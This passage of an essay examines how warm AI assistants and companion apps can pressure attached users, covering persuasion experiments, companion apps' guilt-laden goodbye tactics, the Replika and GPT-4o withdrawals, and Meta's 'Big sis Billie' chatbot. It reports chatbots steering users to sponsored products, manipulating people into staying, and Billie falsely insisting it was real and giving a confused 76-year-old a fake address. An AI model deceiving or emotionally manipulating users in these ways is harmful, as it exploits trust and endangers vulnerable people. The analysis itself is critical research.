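A more specific warning worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any notice, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, they moved 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, they moved 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a warning before the conversation helped.

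The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already realised they were talking to an AI. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchases by over 79%. But people who open Muse or Dots already know they are using an AI, so a label is unlikely to protect them.

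She may not know what the provider has told the assistant to do. A line about commissions, shown under the cruise, would resemble the "Sponsored" label. A notice that quoted an instruction to sell her the cruise would be closer to the one that halved the chatbot's influence, though nobody has shown that it would work as well for purchases. Its effect might also wear off for someone who saw it every evening, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Providers have a reason to dislike such a notice, because participants who read the instructions rated the chatbot five points colder.

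Users can sometimes protect themselves by adding a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on a test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the company running them gently encouraged it. The best request cut such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. The tests involved no human shoppers, and the request only helps users who already suspect they need it.

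### Four weeks with a friendlier model

These experiments were too short for participants to become attached to the AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied attachment directly by making one model more or less friendly and having people use it for a month.

As a language model works out its next word, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, that marks the direction in which friendly, bond-building replies differ from cold and formal ones. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B while it was answering:

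h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. At λ = +1 the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was distant and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. With this method, the researchers could change the dose in small steps, and users couldn't easily talk the model out of its behavior, as they sometimes can when the behavior comes from written instructions.

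In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

The friendlier versions left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did. People also felt about 10 points better understood by the friendlier versions and saw them as about 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, around λ = 0.5, and fell when the model became gushing. The typical model released in 2025 already behaved as if its dose were about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were on the friendly side even if they weren't marketed as companions.

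The friendlier versions had no measurable effect on wellbeing. People found them more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. The friendlier versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when people also used them to discuss personal matters.

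The trial included no sales pitch and no purchases. Its most relevant measure is a reliance score, which combined acting on the AI's advice, using its information, and wanting to bring it problems between sessions. Friendliness raised this score by 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and this effect grew over the month. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. If reliance makes people easy to steer, the topic of conversation may matter more than the assistant's friendliness.

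### Does warmth make an assistant more persuasive?

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this most directly. They asked 407 British adults whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. For some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it related its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies.

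The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but adding both left it roughly as persuasive as the plain version. These changes had no detectable effect on the decision itself. With every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. People moved further from the experts when they thought the assistant was competent, and less far when they felt emotionally comfortable relying on it.

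Similarly, flattery and guilt added nothing to the effect of a hidden goal in Sabour and colleagues, and Gemini did not generally persuade more people when it used more manipulative cues. An emotional style therefore seems to add little or nothing to ordinary persuasion in a single conversation. This is evidence against the idea that a cute character alone makes an assistant dangerous.

It is weaker evidence about the widow, because praise and emojis are not a relationship. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose at the end to spend a little longer saying goodbye to the AI. Its friendliness affected how many did so after a month of conversations, but not after a single conversation. (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes how some companion apps exploit that moment by appealing to guilt or fear of missing out.) If attachment takes weeks to form,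 a twelve-minute experiment can't show its effects. Participants also had none of their own money at stake in the flood budget, whereas a person deciding about her own savings might be more careful, or more anxious for reassurance from someone she trusts.

### What the experiments leave out

The widow's case combines a lasting bond, real money and an assistant that carries out the decision. None of these studies combines all three, and the AI did not make a purchase itself in any of them.

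| Study | Contact with the AI | Money at stake | Who carried out the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Three conversations | None | Nobody |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One conversation | A small bonus | The participant |
| Salvi and colleagues | One shopping session | A book or $1 | The researchers |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | One conversation at most | A share of a £97 lottery prize | The researchers |
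| Yazan and colleagues | One conversation | None | Nobody |
| Kirk and colleagues | Up to four weeks | None | Nobody |

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, likewise calls for experiments that follow users over time and let them see the consequences of the advice. The gap exists partly because it would be unethical to have an AI befriend lonely people for a month and then sell them something harmful.

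The book experiment gives some idea of what might change when an assistant can place orders itself. Participants chose a book, but most gave it up when they faced a second decision. An agent that ordered at the first "yes" would have turned every one of those choices into an order. The comparison is rough, since the dollar gave people a reason to change their minds as well as a chance to. But it suggests that some people who are persuaded don't buy partly because buying takes another step, which agentic assistants remove.

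A bond could also increase an assistant's influence without making any single suggestion more persuasive. An attached user comes back after a sales pitch that might drive another shopper away for good, so the assistant has many more chances to suggest the cruise and can learn when she is most likely to agree. Familiarity could also reduce its influence, because people get bored, and a user who has once caught her assistant selling to her may distrust it from then on. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

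So far, the evidence that a hidden sales goal is dangerous is much stronger than the evidence that affection adds to the danger. A chatbot that people had never used before raised the share choosing sponsored books from about a quarter to well over half, simply because it was instructed to promote them. Meta and OpenAI could leave such instructions out of their assistants without making them less friendly.

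## Companion apps and consent when leaving is costly

Unlike the participants in the experiments, some companion app users have been attached for months or years. Their experiences can show what happens when an attached user tries to leave, and what she loses when the company changes the product. Most of these apps only talk, so they don't provide examples of an attached user making a purchase such as a cruise.

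### Information, capacity and voluntariness

Valid consent needs information, capacity and voluntariness, and the widow may lack the first two. Suppose instead that the user is a recently divorced accountant of 45 who has both. She talks every evening to an assistant that can use her card. One night it proposes a $400 cookery weekend. She has read the terms, knows that the provider earns 8%, and understands what she would be paying for. She doesn't much want to go, but she approves the booking because the assistant has told her it was looking forward to planning this together. Saying no feels like letting it down, and perhaps even like the start of it losing interest in her.

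Voluntariness is the hardest of the three conditions to define. Consent can be voluntary even when refusing would have terrible consequences. A woman with cancer may die if she refuses surgery, yet she can validly consent, because the surgeon didn't give her the cancer. It would be different if the surgeon were also her landlord and asked her to join a drug trial, and she worried that refusing would put her lease at risk. The lease has nothing to do with the trial, and the surgeon controls it. The accountant is more like the tenant than the patient. The friendship she fears losing has nothing to do with the cookery weekend, and the company that earns the commission also controls how warm the assistant will be afterwards.

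Nobody has threatened her, though, and she may be wrong about the risk. A man who buys raffle tickets because he wrongly expects his friend to sulk has still bought them freely. His choice is no longer free if the friend encouraged that expectation or counted on it. Companion apps seem to encourage such expectations. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from the Replika community. That study's main finding was "role-taking", in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to. Someone who believes this will take her companion's suggestion partly as a request for a favour.

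A little arithmetic shows how small the fear can be. Let L be the amount, in dollars, by which a purchase would leave her worse off than not buying. Let R be what the relationship is worth to her, and q the chance, as she sees it, that refusing would spoil it. Other things being equal, she says yes whenever

qR > L

If she would give $5,000 to keep the assistant as it is (R) and fears a 2% chance of losing it if she refuses (q), that fear is enough to make her accept a purchase that leaves her almost $100 worse off. People don't make this calculation explicitly, and feelings aren't so orderly, but the inequality separates two things that a provider can influence. Deeper attachment raises R and any hint of hurt or withdrawal raises q, without affecting what she knows or how clearly she thinks.

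If q is zero, R doesn't damage her consent, however large it is. So dependence alone doesn't make a "yes" invalid. If it did, a devoted user couldn't give valid consent even to a grocery order.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines how apps respond when users say goodbye, which is a small refusal to continue. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all. Across three datasets, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of those with the most messages. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving.

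The researchers then audited the six most downloaded companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, OpenAI's GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. (These are described in the abstract as 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.) Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the overall share to 31.2%.

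| Response to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages the user then sent in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Describes holding the user back, for example by the arm | 13.4% | 1.59 |
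| Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye, for comparison | None | 0.23 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app is weak evidence that the business model explains the difference, and Chai carried advertising but still had the lowest rate of the other five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from popular characters written by users, and a few of those may be meant to be possessive. That wouldn't explain the results for Replika, which offers a single supportive companion. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had designed the tactics or they had emerged from training.

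The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the paper describes three. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. Every tactic kept people longer than the plain farewell did.

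The widely quoted increase of "up to 14x" is in messages after the goodbye, and it comes from only one tactic. When Jessie hinted that there was one more thing to say, the average rose from 0.23 messages to 3.60, and time in the chat rose from 16 seconds to 98. The other four tactics produced roughly four to seven times as many messages as the plain farewell, but because that baseline was so low, this meant only one or two messages.

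Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics but none of the extra time, so people seem to have written back briefly to object. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations that people had continued. In 75.4%, the person said again that they were leaving. In 42.8%, the person replied politely, and one reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough".

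Guilt didn't explain the hint's effect either, which matters because guilt is one of the main things that could undermine an attached user's consent. The researchers had expected this, since guilt usually needs an established bond and these people had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of acquaintance and after fifteen, but ten extra minutes is unlikely to create such a bond.

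The third experiment tested whether these tactics could hurt the company. Its 1,137 participants read a goodbye and an invented app's reply, then rated their reactions out of 100. The average intention to stop using the app was 45.6 after a plain reply, 73.8 when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 70.0 when it pleaded that it existed only for the user. Those two replies also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to say that its maker deserved to be sued. The hint did not measurably increase any of these reactions. It was also the tactic that kept people longest, so a company that tracked only engagement and complaints would have good reason to keep using it.

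The experiments measured whether people kept chatting, and nobody in them approved a purchase. A person who answers one more message out of curiosity may still refuse to spend $400. The study shows that popular apps often push back against a small refusal, and that the pressure works for a minute or so even on people with no attachment to the app. An agentic assistant that used the same wounded tone when a user declined an approval request would be applying that pressure to a decision about money.

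### Replika in 2023

An attached user also has reason to believe her companion could change overnight. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's maker, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide, including subscribers who had been paying for it. About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Companions that used to flirt now bluntly changed the subject. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

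De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning a mental health concern rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022, and it didn't rise after another Replika update that June.

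The researchers also checked the software that had sorted the posts. Of 100 posts it had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether. So the grief was real, but the raw counts overstate it, and people who post on a fan forum are probably more invested than most users.

The same caution applies to the surveys. On average, 101 users recruited on Reddit felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but not closer than to a close family member. When another 120 users imagined losing various things for good, they expected to mourn their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite brand (47) and less than a pet (75).

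An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested the cause more directly. Those who imagined an update that left their companion cold and uninterested scored 50.6 for mourning, against 8.5 for those whose companion stayed the same. An option to go back to the old version helped, but only reduced the first figure to 39.0. In a further experiment, people mourned even when the update was an improvement that made their companion capable of loving 600 other users at the same time. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also reports grief after personality updates.

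The episode raises a problem about information as well as voluntariness. A subscriber in 2022 could have known everything relevant about Replika and still not have known what it would be like the following February, because the company could change the product she had consented to.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

GPT-4o is a closer precedent for Muse and Dots because it belonged to a general assistant and people still became attached to it. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old conversations reopened in the new model.

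People protested at once. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called the old model "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. By the next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people. Within a week, the model was available by default on every paid plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

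OpenAI only partly restored access to GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* noted that free users could get the model back in ChatGPT only by paying $20 a month for Plus. From September, OpenAI could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model regardless of the user's choice, and people had often wanted GPT-4o for those conversations.

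In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both, the combination to expect when people confide in an assistant that also does tasks for them. Some users saw their companion as inseparable from the model; one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also mentioned rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt but are weak evidence about everyone else.

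OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February. It had promised "plenty of notice" and gave 15 days. The company said that its newer models now offered adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't say whether that figure included free users, who had lost the option in August. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model inside their custom assistants until 3 April, seven weeks longer than the people who had grown fond of it.

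Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from both rounds of the protest, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, which the protest failed to stop this time. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28.2% said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. An AI model classified the posts, and the hashtag selects for people who were fighting the decision, so the low interest in alternatives isn't surprising.

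### The provider's bargaining power

In a negotiation, the side that can more easily walk away usually gets the better terms. A customer who dislikes a price can normally go to a rival, but a user attached to her companion can't, because no rival sells it. Wu cites Engels, who argued that customers lose negotiating power over prices and services when they can't take their data with them. Lai calls the extreme case "platform-bound companionship".

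Letting people export their data helps less than one might hope. In July 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed user-created companions on the day new rules took effect. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost one. A graduate student's platform offered to move selected conversations to a separate app, but she couldn't transfer hers because somebody else had created the character. Others could have transferred theirs but chose not to, because they felt a companion rebuilt from its records would not be the same one.

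A provider could in principle charge a user up to R, from the earlier inequality, to let the relationship continue. It doesn't know each person's R, although a year of intimate conversation gives it some idea. Companies have already charged for closeness in milder ways. Luka charged $19.99 a month for features that included naming the chatbot as a partner or spouse. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying customers, which gave free users who were attached to it a new reason to subscribe. Neither case shows that the company set out to exploit anyone. The prices were the same for everybody, and OpenAI said it brought the model back because subscribers had asked for more time and preferred its warmth.

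A provider could ask for permissions as well as money. Suppose new terms allow the accountant's assistant to recommend products from paying partners and place orders under $50 without asking her, and she must either accept them or close her account. In the cookery example she partly imagined the risk to the relationship, but here it is real, and q is close to 1. If she accepted, she would be fully informed and thinking clearly, but she would be giving the standing permission for fear of losing a companion.

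Users have some power when they protest together. Protests led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back within days, and Replika's users got their old companions back after seven weeks of anger and talk of refunds. Large companies dislike press coverage of grieving users. But this power depends on how many users there are. By OpenAI's count, hardly anyone was using GPT-4o by January 2026, and those who still were had no leverage left. A user deciding alone whether to approve an assistant's request has none either.

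### How many people are attached

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Willison put the number of weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, so 0.15% would be about a million people. OpenAI warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and that small changes in method could shift the estimate considerably.

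OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the version released in August. It estimated that undesirable replies of this kind had fallen by about 80% in everyday use. Mental health clinicians who compared replies to similar conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

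OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the test set was built around cases that existing models got wrong, so the 50% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT normally misbehaved, and some of the improvement comes from fixing known failures. An AI model graded the replies against OpenAI's own policies, and even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. More importantly, the test scores replies, for instance on whether they encourage users to see other people, so a model could do well while its users remained as attached as before.

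More recently, Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of companion-app conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, which suggests occasional moments within mostly ordinary talk. The 63.2% looks far higher than OpenAI's 0.15% largely because of what each team counted. Nguyen and colleagues looked for any single sign among people who use companion apps and had agreed to donate their chats, whereas OpenAI looked for heightened attachment among everyone who opened ChatGPT, including people working on spreadsheets. Users of Muse and Dots probably fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of them start to confide in an assistant they got for errands.

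### The right to depend on someone

Many adults want this kind of relationship and know what they are doing. People depend on husbands, sisters and priests, and most would consider a life without such ties worse. Marriage makes many things harder to refuse, yet nobody thinks a man's consent to a week with his in-laws is void because refusing would have hurt his wife. Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without harming a person's wellbeing or autonomy. Telling a user that her evening conversations aren't a real choice would be condescending and usually wrong.

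There is also evidence that companions help. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study that found they reduce loneliness, along with research in which Replika users reported feeling better and even having fewer suicidal thoughts. Part of the loneliness study's data came from 314 people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over one week. The study has the same lead author as the farewell audit, which documented manipulation by companion apps.

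Longer studies are less encouraging. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a friendlier model had no measurable effect on wellbeing. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes joint research by OpenAI and MIT that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. That may be because heavy use harms people or because unhappy people use it more. A companion could also relieve loneliness on a bad evening but do little for it over a year. The evidence shows that these relationships have some value, but the studies are too short to establish that they make lonely people's lives better.

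So the reply largely succeeds as a defence of the relationship, but it does much less to justify a purchase made within one. A man who chooses to rely on his sister hasn't agreed to buy her car. If she pressures him to buy it, they both risk losing the relationship, whereas the assistant risks nothing. Even between people, courts look more closely at a bargain when one party trusts or depends on the other.

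Attempts to end the dependence itself have a poor record. Replika's change began with a regulator trying to protect children, and China's new rules tell companies not to induce emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* credited GPT-5 with improvement in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so replacing GPT-4o may have protected some people while upsetting others. These measures all had a decent purpose but caused grief among the people with the most to lose.

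It would be kinder to leave the attachment alone and make refusing easy. The accountant could keep her assistant, which would be just as warm the morning after she turned down the cookery weekend and wouldn't mention how much it had been looking forward to the trip. Flourish already lets people say goodbye without pressing them to stay. Letting them decline a sale is harder for a provider, because it loses a commission each time the assistant accepts a refusal.

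## The "Big sis Billie" chatbot and a fatal journey

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, grew fond of the chatbot "Big sis Billie" but bought nothing from it. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit it in New York, fell on his way to the train and died three days later. The chatbot could only write messages, so he had to do everything outside the chat himself.

Almost everything public about the case comes from the man's family. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, is based on interviews with his wife and daughter and the full chat transcript, which the family provided. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law journal article by a retired Texas judge, retells the Reuters account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

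### The chat

Wongbandue was 76. A stroke on his 68th birthday had ended his career. He recovered physically but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook, even at home. Apart from his wife and children, his social life was mostly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away, so a safeguard that depended on a diagnosis would probably not have covered him.

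Meta had launched the original Billie in 2023 with Kendall Jenner, a model and reality television star. It deleted that character within a year but kept a variant, Big sis Billie, in Facebook Messenger. The chatbot introduced itself as "your older sister and confidante". Its profile had a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, and the letters "AI" in smaller type under the name. Meta put a notice at the top of the chat that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

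The transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue started the conversation by typing the letter "T", apparently by accident. At first he called Billie his sister and said she should come visit him. The chatbot asked whether he was hinting at something more. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. He never asked for romantic roleplay, but the chatbot soon confessed to feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He replied that they should wait and see, and meet first.

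The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could visit instead, and it replied that it lived a 20-minute drive away and could leave the door unlocked. He asked several times whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a door code and an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City.

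He was the first to mention a meeting, and he chose to travel, though press accounts often say that the chatbot lured him. But he held back twice, and each time the chatbot's next message made the meeting seem closer. When he asked the one question that could have ended the plan, the chatbot gave a false answer.

This was much briefer than the attachments of Replika's long-term users. Horwitz doesn't date the messages, so we can't tell how long he had been thinking about the trip.

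### The day he left

On the morning of 25 March, Linda found him packing. He hadn't lived in New York for decades, and he brushed off her questions about who he was visiting. She suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him.

She put their daughter, Julie, on the phone, but Julie couldn't talk him out of it. Linda took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with neighbours and finally hid his phone. Early that evening his son called the police. The officers told Linda they couldn't stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to put an AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket pocket.

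At 8:45 p.m. he set off for the station at a jog, pulling his suitcase, while his family followed the AirTag on a map. The tag travelled about two miles and stopped beside a university car park a little after 9:15. Linda was about to drive over to collect him when its location jumped to a hospital emergency room. He had fallen, and he wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse 15 minutes later, but he was brain dead. His family took him off life support, and he died on 28 March.

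They didn't find out who the friend was until the day after the fall. They checked his calls and texts first, then opened Messenger, where Billie was at the top of his inbox, just above his family and his friends in Thailand. Linda didn't know who Billie was, but Julie saw at once that it was an AI.

### What Meta allowed and what it changed

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", were more than 200 pages long. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried a second Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules described acceptable chatbot behavior rather than ideal behavior. The passage that caused the most outrage allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. The rules also had no general requirement that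 information be accurate, and one example permitted a chatbot to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals.

Horwitz reports that the rules barred Meta's AI from giving definitive financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users in person. The chatbot therefore apparently broke no rules by sending Wongbandue to an invented flat.

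Current and former employees told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Mark Zuckerberg had complained to product managers in 2024 that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on their claim.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could tell people they were real. It said the chatbot was not Jenner and did not claim to be her, but the family had not complained about that. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples involving children were mistakes and the company had removed them. Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give adults false information and engage in romantic roleplay with them. It was still revising the document and declined to give Reuters the new version.

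Four months after Wongbandue's death, Big sis Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Global Village Space's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* describes later Reuters tests in which chatbots imitating film stars and singers often insisted they were the real people, and they too invited the tester to meet. Meta removed about a dozen of them, but the complaint in the headlines was that the celebrities hadn't given permission.

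Most of the official pressure on Meta concerned children. State attorneys general had already raised the subject in a letter that the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published in May, three months before the Reuters investigation. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots after the criticism that summer. In December the US Virgin Islands sued the company over fraudulent advertisements and child safety, not this death (Reuters, *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams*, 2025). Meta called those allegations "baseless", according to Storyboard18 (2025). No lawsuit by Wongbandue's family seems to have become public, though Browning describes suits over other deaths, including one that Character.AI and Google settled with the mother of a 14-year-old boy. Several states have passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose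 that they aren't human.

Age checks and rules for teenagers would not have protected a man of 76. Companies also have reason to expect adults like him among their users. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2026), cites a business school case study of Replika. According to the case study, the company's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental health problems. The examples included bipolar disorder, terminal illness and divorce.

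### How far the chat caused his death

The transcript is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The claim that he made the journey because of those messages is an inference, but a strong one. He had asked the chatbot for an address and it gave him one in New York, he told his wife he was visiting a friend there, and his family found no one else on his phone whom he might have been visiting.

Julie believes he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. That is plausible, since he had repeatedly asked whether it was real. But he was so confused that he might have misunderstood an honest answer or forgotten it by the time he packed.

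Nobody has reported seeing the fall or knowing what caused it. He was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, which may be enough to explain it. The death certificate attributes his death to "blunt force injuries of the neck".

Without the chat, he would almost certainly not have been near that car park at nine in the evening, so in that sense it helped cause his death. But he could have fallen the same way while hurrying to meet a real friend. When Meta let its chatbots invent invitations, it could more easily have foreseen that a confused man would end up alone in New York at night, looking for a flat that didn't exist.

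Public databases differ on this point. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), whose summary is labeled "AI generated", states that the chatbot "directly contributed" to the death. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) more cautiously calls the chatbot "linked" to the fall and reports a suggestion that its messages contributed to the man's decision to travel. The OECD's firmer wording doesn't seem to rest on any extra evidence.

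### The same journey with an assistant that can act

Suppose Billie had been able to book transport, send messages and see where he was. When it gave him the address, it could also have offered to get him there. Asking for his approval would not have protected him, because he wanted to go and would have said yes. A limit on large purchases would not have protected him either, since a train ticket costs little.

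The family had most of a day to try to dissuade him because he had to pack and get himself to the station. If the chatbot had arranged a car, the car might have arrived before Linda noticed the suitcase. Hiding his phone would also have achieved less, because Muse and Dots keep working after the user closes the app, so a car he had already ordered would still have come.

On the other hand, if an agentic assistant had ordered him a car, he would have avoided the walk on which he fell. He might have reached New York unhurt, rung the wrong doorbell and gone home, or he might have wandered the streets until morning. We can't say that the assistant would have made that night more deadly.

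Booking a ride would also have tested the chatbot's story, because a driver needs a specific destination, while an invented address only has to seem plausible in a chat. New York has more than one Main Street, and the chatbot hadn't named a borough. Because of this ambiguity, a careful system would have stopped to check who lived at the address, but one trained mainly to finish its tasks might have picked the most likely match and sent him to a stranger's home.

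With access to his messages, the assistant could have asked Linda whether she knew about the trip. But if he had asked it to keep her calm, it could have written to her in his name, falsely saying that he was staying with an old colleague.

A log might have helped most, because Linda spent the day trying to talk her husband out of visiting a friend she couldn't identify. One line recording a trip to meet Big sis Billie would have been enough for Julie, who recognised the chatbot as soon as she saw the messages. However, he was an adult with a right to private conversations, and he might particularly not have wanted his wife to read these. An alert could have told a trusted contact only that he was about to travel to meet an AI character, without sharing anything he had written.

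A delay might have moved the trip into daylight, or past the bout of confusion. But, as the police officers had found, nobody could make him stay. He had resisted his family's efforts since the morning, and if an assistant had put a hold on his ticket, he could still have walked to the station, as he did.

His family could see where he was, but nobody was with him when he fell. An assistant that detected his sudden stop might have called for help a few minutes sooner, which could matter to someone who isn't breathing.

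These checks would also need some independence from the character. If Billie had decided whether the trip was safe, the system that invented the flat would also have been the one checking it. Meta knew, as Linda did not, that Billie was one of the company's own characters and had no home to visit. A separate agent, like the Sentinel that checks Muse's actions, could have compared the booking with that fact.

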